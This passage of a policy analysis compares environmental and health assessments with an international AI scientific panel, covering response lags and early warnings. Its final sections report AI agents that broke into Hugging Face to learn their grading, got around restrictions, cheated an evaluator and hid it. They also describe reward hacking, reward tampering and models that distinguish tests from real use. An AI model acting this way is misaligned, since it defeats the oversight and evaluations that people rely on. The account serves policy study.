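Other producers had even less to lose. Hoechst, the largest German producer, earned only 0.5% of its turnover from CFCs. It accepted an eventual phase-out in December 1988, after a parliamentary commission called for a 95% cut, and later became the first chemical company to stop making them. All the firms had the same evidence, but it had most effect on those that could afford to give up CFCs.

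### Did substitutes come before the treaty?

Pielke and Parson disagree about whether DuPont already had a replacement for CFCs. The answer could help governments facing other problems decide whether to wait for cheap technology or regulate first and expect the technology to follow.

In Dialogue Earth's *Technology was the key factor in saving the ozone layer*, Pielke concludes that promising technology made regulation easier. He notes that DuPont identified the leading alternative, HFC-134a, in 1976, patented a way to make it in 1980, and applied for more than 20 patents on alternatives shortly before and after the treaty. The American public, he adds, was not especially worried. In a poll in the winter of 1987–88, Americans ranked ozone 14th among 28 environmental problems.

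Parson replied to this kind of argument in Grist (2011). He agrees that chemists knew of plausible alternatives from the mid-1970s. But DuPont reported in 1979 that they would cost at least twice as much as CFCs and need ten years of research, and the company stopped work on them once the threat of regulation faded. It said the same in 1986, having done no more research. The breakthroughs that made alternatives practical began in early 1988, after governments had agreed to the 50% cut.

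Parson has the better case on timing. A patented process needs much more development before it yields a product that works in millions of refrigerators, and DuPont's spending rose and fell with the threat of regulation. Pielke is right that negotiators would probably have been more cautious if chemists had known of no alternative at all. Governments in 1987 had reason to think substitutes were possible, but did not know they would be cheap.

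### How the treaty grew stronger

A 50% cut would not have saved the ozone layer, because CFCs last for decades and would have continued to build up. The treaty succeeded because governments kept tightening it. Article 6 of the Montreal Protocol requires them to assess its controls at least every four years, beginning in 1990. Under Article 2, they must first try to agree on deeper cuts by consensus, but can adopt them by a two-thirds vote if that fails. Such a decision binds all parties and normally takes effect six months after they receive notice, without ratification. Adding new chemicals is slower, because countries must ratify an amendment.

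Independent groups of experts on science, environmental effects, technology and economics supplied the assessments. The technology group was the most unusual. Parson explains in *The Technology Assessment Approach to Climate Change* (Issues in Science and Technology) that its organisers recruited mainly from companies that used CFCs, such as makers of electronics and refrigerators. They excluded CFC producers until 1990 because negotiators did not trust them.

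Companies rarely lend their best engineers to a body that might help to regulate them. They did so here because they already faced the 50% cut, expected further cuts and needed help finding alternatives. Organisers chose members for each working group who had rival commercial interests and overlapping knowledge, so that if a refrigeration engineer exaggerated the merits of one chemical, someone from another firm could say so. According to Parson, the group often reported that cuts could go further and faster than people had believed, and it was usually right or slightly too cautious.

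Its first report, in 1989, concluded that countries could cut the main CFCs by over 95% by 2000. In London the next year, governments agreed to end their production and use by that year. A second report in 1991 found that nearly all consumption could end between 1995 and 1997. In Copenhagen in 1992, governments brought the deadline for developed countries forward to 1996.

Industry had less reason to hurry with HCFCs, the less damaging chemicals it had begun to sell as replacements for CFCs. Governments protected the industry's investment in HCFCs for decades. In 1995 the technology and economics group, whose experts had helped speed up the end of CFCs, advised that an earlier HCFC phase-out would cost too much, which helped to delay it. Falkner considers this evidence that companies, through their control of technology, limited what governments thought possible.

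Developing countries received more time, and from 1990 a fund paid for their transition. *We Solved the Ozone Hole Problem 40 Years Ago*, a set of interviews by the Geneva science-diplomacy foundation GESDA, puts the fund at $4 billion by 2019. Trade restrictions gave countries another reason to join, and Frank Biermann, one of the scholars interviewed, says it is still unclear whether the fund or the restrictions worked better. World production of ozone-depleting chemicals has fallen by 98%. Scientists advising the treaty reported in 2022 that the ozone layer should return to its 1980 condition by about 2040 over most of the world and 2066 over Antarctica.

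### Acid rain: a model that governments could use

Acid rain was a harder political problem, because the countries that caused it were often not the ones that suffered. Coal-burning power stations release sulphur dioxide, which wind can carry for hundreds of kilometres before it falls as acid. Swedish and Norwegian scientists blamed British and continental power stations for killing fish in Scandinavian lakes. In 1979 European and North American countries signed a convention on cross-border air pollution, but it did not require them to cut emissions. West Germany resisted cuts until the early 1980s, when its own forests appeared to be dying.

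In a 1985 protocol, many countries agreed to cut sulphur emissions by at least 30% from 1980 levels by 1993. Britain and Poland refused to sign. The uniform target was simple but had little scientific basis, because a tonne of sulphur does far more damage on thin Scandinavian soils than in the sea.

For the next agreement, negotiators used RAINS, a computer model from the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, a research centre near Vienna that had members from both sides of the Cold War. RAINS combined information on each country's emissions, where the wind carried them, how much acid the ecosystems there could tolerate, and what it would cost to reduce pollution at the source. A negotiator could choose a level of protection and see the cheapest way to divide the cuts among countries.

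The result was the sulphur protocol signed in Oslo in June 1994, which set a different limit for each country. Britain promised to cut its emissions by 80% from 1980 levels by 2010, and Spain by 35% by 2000. Negotiators had started from a scenario in which countries would close 60% of the gap between actual pollution and what ecosystems could tolerate, and they bargained over departures from it. Britain, for example, insisted on a later date than the scenario required. But they all worked from the same calculation, which used data that governments had supplied themselves.

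Sulphur emissions in Europe fell by about three-quarters between 1990 and 2011. European Community law required cleaner power stations from 1988, but emissions also fell because heavy industry collapsed in eastern Europe after 1989 and power companies switched from coal to gas. A case study in Clark and colleagues' book attributes the growing influence of acid rain assessments in central and eastern Europe mainly to political change in the region.

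The United States studied acid rain for ten years, then made its main decision with little help from the results. Congress set up the National Acid Precipitation Assessment Program in 1980 to advise on policy. According to Pielke and Betsill, a new director turned it towards basic research, its first assessment appeared two years late, and its final one was not ready in time for the debate over the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990. A congressional aide called it "totally irrelevant" to that law. Congress still required large cuts in sulphur emissions, which power companies could meet by trading permits. An assessment can therefore fail to inform policy even when the problem it covers is being solved.

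### Biodiversity: targets without much change

Governments founded the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES) in 2012. It works much like the IPCC, and governments approve its summaries too, although Oweke puts its assessment cycle at about three years. In May 2019 it published its first global assessment, which estimated that around one million animal and plant species faced extinction, many within decades.

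Governments used the assessment when they negotiated new targets under the Convention on Biological Diversity, a 1992 treaty that nearly every country except the United States has joined. The Kunming-Montreal framework, adopted in December 2022, cites the IPBES report as evidence that biodiversity is deteriorating worldwide. Its 23 targets for 2030 include protecting 30% of the world's land and 30% of its seas, and cutting subsidies that harm nature by at least $500 billion a year.

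The agreement's text clearly draws on the evidence, but the effect of that evidence on what countries do is much harder to see. Governments fully met none of the 20 earlier targets they had set for 2020. New national plans were due by the convention's summit in Cali, Colombia, in late 2024, but only 44 of the 196 parties had submitted one when it ended. Protected areas then covered about 17.6% of land and inland waters and 8.4% of the sea, though an area can be legally protected and still have no rangers.

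Few industries could solve biodiversity loss by changing one product. Its main causes include farming, fishing, logging and pollution, and the world has more than 500 million farms. A farmer who clears forest to grow soya usually has no substitute for the land, and most of the benefits of leaving the forest alone go to other people.

### How the cases compare

The scores below are rough judgements, made with knowledge of how each case turned out.

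| | Ozone | European acid rain | Climate | Biodiversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of producers | Few: five firms dominated | Moderate: power stations and factories in about 30 countries | Very many | Very many |
| Cost of substitutes | Uncertain in 1987, low soon after | Moderate: filters and cleaner fuels | High at first; now low for electricity, higher elsewhere | High, and often none exists |
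| Visibility of harm | High after 1985 | High: dead lakes and damaged forests | Low at first, now rising | Mostly low and gradual |
| Treaty ready to use findings | Yes; parties can vote for deeper cuts | Yes; separate limits for each country | Yes, but by consensus and national pledges | Yes, but countries set their own contributions |
| Outcome | Production down 98% | Sulphur down about three-quarters | Emissions up by more than half since 1990 | Decline continues |

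Cost and the number of polluters match the outcomes best. The two problems with fewer polluters and affordable remedies improved, and the other two got worse. But low cost cannot explain why governments acted on ozone in 1987, when industry still expected substitutes to be expensive. Regulation then helped make the substitutes cheap, so their low cost was partly a result of the decision to act. Germany's law on solar electricity later helped make solar power cheaper in a similar way.

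Clark and colleagues' conditions are better at explaining why particular assessments succeeded or failed than whether whole problems were solved. RAINS used data that negotiators accepted to answer a question they were asking, while the American acid rain programme produced respected science too late. Governments also accept the IPCC's physical science, yet emissions rose. The theory is compatible with this, because its conditions were never meant to be sufficient. But almost any other failure would be compatible with it too, which makes it hard to test. Researchers would have to ask users what they thought of an assessment before anyone knew whether it had worked.

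Haas's networks helped in Washington, where scientists and officials worked closely together. They explain less about Britain and France, which had their own large CFC producers and resisted controls until late in the negotiations. Climate scientists also have access to governments, but their results have been weaker, which Haas blames on the IPCC's design. He told GESDA that Americans thought the ozone treaty had moved too fast, and that the IPCC was therefore made "slow and cumbersome", with diplomats writing its summaries. That may explain some of the delay, but a faster IPCC would still have faced opposition from oil exporters.

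Sarewitz's argument fits climate and biodiversity, where countries argue much less about the evidence than about who should pay. Ozone looks like a counterexample, since DuPont changed its position about nine days after a scientific report. Sarewitz replies that science, diplomacy and technology were already moving in the same direction and reinforced one another. His reply is reasonable, but in making it he concedes that a new finding can matter a great deal at the right moment. The evidence persuaded DuPont that its old business was ending and that it should lead the move to a new one, not that it should sacrifice its business.

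A treaty was ready in all four cases, so having one is not enough. Unlike the others, the ozone treaty let a majority impose deeper cuts on a reluctant minority. Climate negotiators have no such rule, and oil exporters would probably not have accepted one. Voting rules may therefore reflect how much governments already agreed, as well as helping them to act.

Comparing these four cases can show which conditions tend to accompany success, but not how much each contributes. Ozone scores well on nearly every condition and biodiversity scores badly on most, so every explanation fits both cases. All four are environmental problems that scholars chose to study because they are well known, and none can be compared with a case in which governments faced the same problem without an assessment.

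### Where AI fits

AI most resembles the ozone case in having few producers. A handful of companies, nearly all of them American or Chinese, develop the most capable models. But some developers publish their models' weights, the numerical values that a model learns in training, and anyone with suitable computers can then run or alter the model. CFC production could not spread this way because it required a factory.

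Restricting advanced AI looks much more costly for its developers than restricting CFCs was for chemical companies. Hoechst could give up CFCs and lose 0.5% of its turnover, whereas advanced AI is the main business of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Advanced AI also has no obvious substitute. A developer that tested its models for longer or released them more slowly would lose customers to any competitor that did not. Common rules would remove that disadvantage, and American chemical companies wanted European ones to face the same limits for the same reason.

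Some harms from AI, such as sexualised deepfakes, are already visible. Losing control of a highly autonomous system is harder to see in advance, and no measurement is yet as simple as a 40% fall in ozone. Sarewitz would also expect scientific assessments of AI to have difficulty prompting action, because people who agree about a model's abilities can still disagree about how much risk is worth taking for faster medical research or economic growth.

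The Panel does not report to a treaty body. If it published a finding as striking as that of the Ozone Trends Panel, governments would discuss it at the Global Dialogue, where they cannot vote for stricter controls. National governments could still respond on their own, as the United States did when it restricted CFCs in spray cans in 1978.

Because frontier AI has few producers, an agreement between the United States and China would cover most of its development. However, the two are rivals, and either can block an agreement. CFCs gave no country a military advantage, but both governments see AI as a source of military and economic power, so each has reason to fear that restraint would help the other. Morse and colleagues warned in 2025 that excluding the leading AI countries from their proposed council would significantly undermine the Panel's credibility and legitimacy. One of those countries,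 the United States, now opposes the Panel. A deal between a few powers could also meet resistance from other countries. Matthew Paterson, another of the scholars GESDA interviewed, recalls that five countries drafted the 2009 Copenhagen climate accord and that countries left out of the talks rejected it.

The ozone technology group's experience also suggests that the Panel will struggle to get the knowledge it most needs from companies. CFC users sent their best engineers to the group because a 50% cut was coming and they needed help to meet it. Parson found that when companies thought they could block further controls, the experts they sent were less serious and the reports were weaker. Morse and colleagues expect AI firms to share more of their knowledge if experts meet them regularly, but no international rule puts those firms under similar pressure.

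For climate policy, Parson advised dividing the problem into pieces small enough for a group of engineers to solve. The Panel could do something similar in its thematic briefs. For example, it could examine how to test whether a model can help an amateur carry out a cyberattack. This question is narrow, and specialists at rival companies understand it well enough to challenge one another's claims. Companies would have a reason to take part if governments had already said they would require such tests.

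## When does clear evidence arrive too late?

Two chemists linked CFCs to ozone loss in 1974, and rich countries had until 1996 to stop producing them. Governments could take 22 years because the damage built up slowly and the ozone layer recovers once the chlorine has gone. If the damage had been much faster, or permanent, equally good research might have come too late for governments to use.

### The evidence dilemma

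The Panel took the idea of an evidence dilemma from the International AI Safety Report, a review of research on advanced AI that grew out of a 2023 summit in Britain. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that a government that acts too early may entrench measures that do not work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. The previous edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), warned that if AI's abilities improved suddenly, waiting could "even make mitigation impossible".

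In its executive summary, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI mentions only the danger of deciding too late. It says that by the time governments have the evidence for their decisions, "it might be too late to make them". An official who read only the summary might conclude that earlier rules are always better.

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a similar problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is young, governments can still control it but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. Once the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). By then companies have invested in the technology, customers depend on it, and both will resist change. Collingridge therefore worried about entrenchment as well as speed,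 and a slow-growing technology can become entrenched too. He wanted governments to favour decisions they could correct later, for example by keeping several technologies available instead of relying on one.

Collingridge's dilemma is not absolute. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, points out that rich countries have controlled technologies many times. For example, they let millions of dirty cars onto the roads, then made manufacturers clean them up. According to the article, this counts as success only if the environment does not suddenly collapse or suffer permanent damage in the meantime.

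According to the same article, governments have had most success with new technologies that cause familiar kinds of harm, such as air pollution, and with systems like nuclear power stations and airliners, where a few competent operators can build in precautions. They have struggled with unfamiliar kinds of harm, with risks that depend on how people respond to a technology, and with technologies whose abilities are broad and poorly defined. General-purpose AI presents all three difficulties. Its one advantage is that, like nuclear power, it has few leading producers.

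### The response lag

The response lag is the time from the first clear sign of a problem to the moment when a measure against it takes effect. It has five stages:

- detecting: someone notices the sign and reports it
- studying: researchers find out what causes the problem and how serious it is
- assessing: a body such as the Panel weighs the research
- deciding: a government chooses a measure and adopts it
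- putting into effect: officials and companies carry it out

Evidence arrives too late when these stages together take longer than the time left before lock-in, the point after which nobody can reverse a harm or steer a technology at acceptable cost. Suppose the five stages take 6, 12, 12, 18 and 12 months, or five years in all, and lock-in is four years away. Halving the assessment stage would save six months, but the measure would still come six months too late unless governments also decided faster.

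The stages can overlap. The 1977 American law on ozone settled part of the decision before the research was complete, which shortened what came afterwards. Uncertainty can also lengthen the decision stage. The law review article cites three fisheries scientists, Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters, who argued that when nobody knows how many fish a fishery can safely lose, political pressure pushes officials towards the optimistic estimate. The catch may then stay too high while more research is done.

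With AI, even detecting a danger is difficult. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. The Panel lists several remedies, including harder tests, methods for examining a model's inner workings, and monitoring after release, and calls the evidence dilemma "serious but not insurmountable". These remedies would mainly speed up detection and study, and governments could still take years to act on the results.

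Lock-in can also be immediate. A developer that has published a model's weights cannot recall the copies. If evidence of a dangerous ability emerges a week later, it is too late for that model, although it may be in time for the next one.

### How much a problem grows during the lag

A problem that doubles in size every d months grows by a factor of 2^(L/d) during a lag of L months. Over a two-year lag, a problem that doubles every six months doubles four times and becomes 16 times as large. One that doubles every ten years becomes only about 1.15 times as large. A measure based on the original evidence would be nearly the right size for the slow problem but far too small for the fast one.

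The formula can also give the time left before lock-in. Suppose governments lose control of a problem once it reaches ten times its present size, which takes about 3.3 doublings. They then have 33 years if it doubles every ten years, but only 20 months if it doubles every six months. A two-year lag is harmless in the slow case but four months too long in the fast one.

Shortening the lag therefore matters much more for fast problems. If it is cut from two years to one, the fast problem grows by a factor of 4 instead of 16, and the slow problem by a factor of 1.07 instead of 1.15.

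However, few things double at a steady rate for long. An epidemic runs out of people to infect, and a technology may run out of money or electricity. Harm may also grow more slowly or more quickly than what researchers can measure. At the Panel's doubling time of four to seven months, the length of software tasks that AI agents can complete would grow 11 to 64 times in two years, but the danger from those agents would not necessarily grow by the same factor.

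### When is it better to wait?

Waiting can be sensible even when a danger is serious, because the danger may turn out not to exist. A simple model compares the two choices. Acting now costs C and prevents the harm. If a government waits, it learns whether the danger is real, and the probability that it is real is p. If so, there is a probability q that the government can still act, again at cost C. Otherwise it suffers the harm, H. The expected cost of waiting, meaning the average over all these outcomes, is:

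p[qC + (1 − q)H]

Suppose a danger has a 10% chance of being real and would cause a loss of 100, while acting to prevent it would mean a loss of 4. If a government waits for clear evidence and has a probability q of still being able to act once it knows the facts, its expected loss is 0.1 × [4q + 100(1 − q)], or 10 − 9.6q. It should wait only if q is above 0.625, because only then is this less than the loss of 4 from acting now. The expected loss from waiting is about 1.4 if q is 90% and 5.2 if q is 50%.

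The probability q that the government can finish responding before lock-in depends on its response lag. A slow government should therefore act on weaker evidence than a fast one, but slow governments usually find early action hardest.

The model makes strong assumptions. It treats action as completely effective whenever it comes, and later action as no more expensive than early action. It assumes that no harm occurs during the wait, that waiting settles the question, and that the government can undo an unnecessary rule for free. It also ignores attitudes to risk, although many people would pay extra to avoid a catastrophe. Changing one assumption at a time moves the threshold:

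| Change to the example | Waiting is better only if q is above |
|---|---|
| None | 0.63 |
| The danger is 5% likely | 0.21 |
| The danger is 20% likely | 0.83 |
| Later action costs three times as much | 0.68 |
| Harm of 20 occurs during the wait, even if later action succeeds | 0.79 |
| Undoing an unnecessary early rule costs another 4 | 0.25 |

The result depends heavily on p, the probability of the danger, which is usually what people disagree about most. If p is below 4%, waiting is better whatever the value of q, because the expected harm is smaller than the cost of preventing it. The Panel gave no probabilities for its gravest warnings, so a government using this model would have to find them elsewhere.

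### Keeping options open

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, explained why an irreversible choice deserves extra caution when better information is on its way. Suppose a dam would be worth 16, and the valley it would flood is worth either 30 or nothing, with equal probability. The valley is worth 15 on average, so building the dam looks slightly better. But if a study will reveal the valley's value next year, the government can wait, then keep the valley if it is worth 30 and build the dam if it is worth nothing. Waiting is worth 23 on average, 7 more than building now, so the government should wait unless a year's delay costs more than 7.

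Supporters of early regulation can use this argument against releasing a technology that nobody could withdraw, but opponents can also use it against the regulation. Robert Pindyck, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, pointed out in 2000 that environmental policy involves two kinds of irreversible choice. Pollution may do permanent damage, which favours acting early, but a company cannot recover the money it has spent on complying with a rule, which favours waiting. Rules can also become entrenched, as Collingridge argued technologies do. A licensing system for AI could be hard to remove once officials' jobs depended on it and large companies valued it as an obstacle to smaller rivals.

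Whether a government should act early or wait for clearer evidence depends on which of the available steps would be hardest to undo. Early measures differ greatly in this respect. It is much easier to cancel a duty to report accidents than to revive an industry after a ban.

### Asbestos: late for some, in time for others

The European Environment Agency, which advises the European Union, included asbestos in *Late lessons from early warnings*, its 2001 study of how governments handled dangerous substances and technologies. For each case, the agency asked contributors when the first credible scientific warning came and what regulators then did, according to the study's concluding chapter, *Twelve late lessons*.

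British factory inspectors reported in 1898 that asbestos dust was harming workers. A 1930 government study found scarred lungs in about a quarter of 363 asbestos workers. Ministers introduced rules on dust the next year, but these covered only part of the industry, and inspectors rarely prosecuted anyone.

The evidence on cancer came later. In 1955 the epidemiologist Richard Doll showed that men who had worked for decades in an English asbestos factory had about ten times the normal risk of lung cancer. In 1960 doctors in South Africa linked asbestos to mesothelioma, a fatal cancer that usually affects the lining of the lungs. Some of their patients had never worked with asbestos but had lived near the mines.

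Mesothelioma typically appears more than 30 years after exposure to asbestos, and no treatment can remove the fibres. The evidence linking the two, found in 1960, came too late for people who had breathed in asbestos in the 1930s. It came in time for people who started work in 1965, but Britain's asbestos imports kept rising until the early 1970s, and the country did not ban the most common type until 1999. The Netherlands introduced a ban in 1993. By one estimate, a Dutch ban in 1965, when the link was plausible but not yet proven, would have spared about 34,000 people.

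Most of the delay after 1960 was in deciding whether to act. Asbestos was cheap and resisted fire, and the companies that sold it disputed the evidence. Other industries have used the same tactic. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) cites the debates over tobacco around 1965 and fossil fuels around 1985, when demands for more evidence helped to delay regulation.

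### COVID-19: one month

The COVID-19 pandemic went through the same stages in weeks. By the end of January 2020, doctors had described the first 41 patients admitted to hospital in Wuhan, six of whom had died. Researchers in Hong Kong had estimated that cases in Wuhan were doubling about every six days. On 30 January the World Health Organization declared an international emergency, its highest level of alarm at the time.

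South Korea approved a commercial test for the virus on 4 February. After struggling to test enough people during a 2015 outbreak of another coronavirus, it had changed its law so it could approve tests quickly in an emergency. It recorded fewer than 300 deaths from COVID-19 by the end of June. Britain did much less in February, abandoned most contact tracing on 12 March for lack of capacity, and ordered people to stay at home on 23 March. Britain's public inquiry called February "a lost month" in its report of November 2025.

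British advisers thought in mid-March that cases were doubling every five or six days, but the true figure was probably closer to three. A week's delay means 2.2 times as many infections if cases double every six days, and five times as many if they double every three. The inquiry cited modelling that a lockdown one week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England, nearly half of those in the first wave. The effect is smaller than fivefold growth would suggest, partly because many people had already begun to stay at home.

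Some evidence did come too late. Genetic studies later found that travellers had brought the virus into Britain more than a thousand times, mostly from Italy, Spain and France. Officials who had been watching for arrivals from China could not have known this in February. But South Korea's response shows that the evidence available at the time was enough to justify expanding testing. A lockdown in February would have been much harder to defend, because it would have cost far more and the chance of a major epidemic in Britain was still uncertain. Britain made too few of the cheap preparations that month that would have kept later choices open.

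### Swine flu in 1976: acting on a false alarm

In 1976, the United States acted quickly against a flu epidemic that never came. *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter by Hansen and Tickner in the European Environment Agency's second volume of cases, describes what happened. In January, 12 soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a respiratory infection, and one died after a forced march. The cause was a new strain of flu that resembled the virus behind the 1918–19 pandemic, which killed at least 40 million people.

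Federal health officials had several reasons to expect an epidemic. New strains often caused a few cases at the end of one flu season and an epidemic in the next. Major epidemics seemed to come about every 11 years, and the last had been in 1968. Every previous new strain had caused a major epidemic. In March the experts President Gerald Ford consulted voted unanimously for a national vaccination campaign, and he asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole population.

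About 40 million people had received the vaccine when officials suspended the campaign that December. Doctors had reported 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, and six of them were fatal. Between one in 100,000 and one in 200,000 vaccinated people had developed it, compared with fewer than one in a million of everyone else. Over 4,100 lawsuits followed, and the government paid $83 million in compensation.

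Hansen and Tickner conclude that even in hindsight the decision was not obviously wrong. The pandemics of 1957 and 1968 had cost the country $7 billion and $3.9 billion. If the vaccine could have prevented losses on that scale, and there was no time to wait, spending $135 million made economic sense as long as the chance of a pandemic was above about 2% for losses like those of 1957, or 3.5% for losses like those of 1968. The final bill, including legal costs, was probably about $225 million, which raises those thresholds to about 3% and 6%. These figures leave out the people the vaccine harmed and the tens of thousands who died in each of the earlier pandemics.

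The stronger criticism is that officials barely considered producing the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic, as one member of the committee that advised on vaccines had suggested. If no pandemic came, the government could have thrown the vaccine away without injecting anyone. The head of the federal disease centre thought that distribution would take too long, and he had reason to worry, because in 1957 only about a quarter of the doses had reached patients before the main outbreaks. But the committee's minutes record no real discussion of the idea. The campaign also continued after two later studies in which volunteers and monkeys developed only mild illness.

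### How often are early warnings wrong?

The swine flu campaign is one of only four false alarms that Hansen and Tickner accepted. The others were an American decision to plant extra maize in 1971 against a crop disease that did much less damage than expected, warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, and a long reluctance to approve food irradiation, which kills germs.

The European Environment Agency had been looking for cases of unnecessary precaution for years. Every case in its 2001 volume was a danger on which governments had acted too late. edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows* reported that the authors had to judge decisions by the "spirit of the times", not by hindsight, and that the agency had found no case of unnecessary precaution strong enough to include. The second volume, *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), was partly meant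 to fill this gap.

Hansen and Tickner collected 88 cases that other writers had called overreactions. About a third turned out to be real risks, and they thought the evidence was still unsettled in another third. In most of the rest, regulators had never acted, the critics had overlooked another danger from the same source, or a measure against one risk had created a different one. They counted a case as a false alarm only if officials had acted and scientists had at least "high confidence" that the danger did not exist. Only four cases met this test, so they concluded that fear of false alarms was "misplaced".

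Their evidence does not support such a strong conclusion. The 88 cases are rules and warnings that somebody had complained about, mostly taken from a handful of books, rather than a sample of precautionary rules. Four of the 88, or one in 22, are confirmed false alarms, but many others remain undecided. If only the real risks and confirmed false alarms count, the share of false alarms rises to about one in eight. Both figures are rough, but the difference shows how much the result depends on the treatment of undecided cases.

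The Scientific Alliance, a British group that often opposed environmental regulation, attacked the definition in an opinion article published by Cambridge Network. It complained that Hansen and Tickner had left disputed subjects such as genetically modified crops in the unsettled group. It also raised the scare over a supposed link between autism and the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine. Hansen and Tickner excluded this case because no government had restricted the vaccine, but frightened parents still refused it, which put their children at risk. The Alliance is a partisan critic, but its objection about the vaccine is fair, because a false warning can do harm even when it leads to no regulation.

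A more basic limitation is that the agency chose the cases in the 2001 volume for their bad outcomes, so they can show how governments miss warnings but not how often warnings are right. A government needs that frequency to estimate p. Allan Mazur, whose work also supplied some of the 88 cases, used a better method. He took 31 health warnings from the 1950s and 1960s, both true and false, and looked for early features that distinguished the real dangers. Among other things, he examined who had raised each alarm, what biases its main supporters had, and how the media covered it.

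Even a perfect sample would leave some cases in doubt, because successful prevention can look like a false alarm. The edie report mentions the millennium bug, a fault that could make computers misread the year 2000, as a possible case for future study. Companies and governments spent heavily to fix it, and little went wrong. People still disagree about whether the spending prevented serious failures or was wasted.

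### Late evidence and ignored evidence

Evidence arrives too late when governments could not have had it in time to prevent the harm. A long delay does not prove this, because governments may have had the evidence in time and done nothing. In that case, more research would probably not have helped, and the fault lies in the later stages of the response. Evidence was probably not too late if someone else acted on the same information, as South Korea did in February 2020. The European Environment Agency found that the governments studied in its first volume had often ignored clear evidence of hazards.

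AI presents both problems. The Panel cites an estimate that people have made sexualised deepfakes of 1.2 million children across 11 countries. It also reports that the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, assessed more than 8,000 AI-generated images and videos of child sexual abuse in 2025. Governments do not need another assessment to know that this harm is real, although they may need help choosing a remedy.

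Laboratory tests like those the Panel cites cannot show the likelihood of a catastrophic loss of control over highly autonomous systems. The clearest evidence would be a serious loss of control outside the laboratory, but governments might not be able to reverse it, depending on how far the system had spread by then.

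## Can the Panel's reports keep pace with AI?

The Panel's main product is a yearly report, although the United Nations calls the Panel "a scientific body designed to move with the technology". The next report is due in May 2027, ten months after the first. Between reports, the Panel relies on thematic briefs, and it published two in 2026.

### How fast the preliminary report aged

In July the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reported a top score of 45% on Humanity's Last Exam. Four months later Anthropic reported 74.2% for one of its new models, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). The two scores may not be comparable, because Anthropic let its model use tools, which usually means web search and running code, and the Panel does not say whether the models behind its figure had any.

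Tools can add several points to a score. When Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, it reported 37.5% on the same exam without tools and 45.8% with them. If tools helped Claude Fable 5.2 about as much, about 21 of the 29 points between the two scores would come from better models and the rest from tools. This is a rough estimate because newer models may make better use of tools. Even so, the Panel's number was well out of date by November.

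The exam's makers have also issued a refined version with 1,000 questions, so the Panel may have to quote a score from a different test next year.

Some of the Panel's evidence was already old in July. To show that AI can help with AI research, the Panel cited tests in which agents outperformed human researchers on tasks of up to two hours. METR had first published those results in November 2024. The Panel called them "a floor, not a ceiling" and acknowledged that AI's abilities had improved since then.

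The length of the software tasks that AI agents can complete suggests how much more out of date the report could become. METR measures this length by the time a human expert would need for the same task. At the Panel's doubling time of four to seven months, it would multiply by about 2.7 to 5.7 between July 2026 and May 2027. If agents could complete a four-hour task in July, they could complete one of 11 to 23 hours by the time the next report appears. The Panel's data ended in May 2026, so the figures will be a year old by then, and task length would have multiplied by 3.3 to 8 since the data ended. The Panel's chart shows a doubling time of 4.6 months since October 2024, near the fast end of the four-to-seven-month range.

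Much of the report will last longer. The American share of computing power and the shortage of clinics that can follow up patients screened by an AI tool are both unlikely to change much in ten months. A health ministry could still use those findings in 2027. The figures on what the best models can do go out of date fastest, and governments need those most when they judge how dangerous a model might be.

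### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 21 July, 20 days after the Panel launched its report, OpenAI announced that two of its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had been testing the models' cybersecurity skills. *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (Sherman, 2026) identifies one as GPT-5.6 Sol and the other as a more capable model. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) says that hundreds of agents gained access to the internet and attacked Hugging Face to find out how OpenAI was grading them.

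The Panel later dated the agents' wider misconduct to between May and July. The agents got around restrictions, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, and no human directed the individual steps. Some of this had therefore begun before the preliminary report came out. That report's example of AI systems breaking their safety instructions came from laboratory tests.

### What the first brief concluded

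The Panel published its first thematic brief on 21 September, as world leaders gathered in New York for the General Assembly. This was two months after OpenAI's announcement and less than four weeks after the most detailed evidence was released. On 26 August OpenAI issued a 38-page technical report, having worked on it with the security company CrowdStrike and the outside research groups METR and Redwood Research, according to MLex's *OpenAI issues technical report on Hugging Face hack* (2026). METR published its own investigation the same day.

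The Panel defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, limit or stop an AI system that acts on its own. In the Panel's press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), Bengio says researchers had long warned of three conditions that could lead to it: a goal that conflicts with what people want, the ability to pursue that goal, and surroundings that allow it. He says all three have now occurred together in a real system.

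The Panel thought the immediate lesson was that OpenAI had neglected basic cybersecurity. It was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they have done. Developers train agents by rewarding high scores, and an agent may learn to score well without doing what its designers wanted (reward hacking) or to interfere with the scoring (reward tampering). More capable agents are better at finding such loopholes and hiding that they use them. The Panel therefore concluded that stopping these agents did not show that people could stop stronger ones.

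A government's response depends on which of these problems it thinks is more serious. If poor security was the main cause, companies can fix it with methods they already know. If training was the cause, better security would contain the agents only until they became skilled enough to get past it.

The Panel declined to estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when it might happen. It also refused to treat that uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable. Both positions are sound, but like the preliminary report, they leave governments without a probability of losing control.

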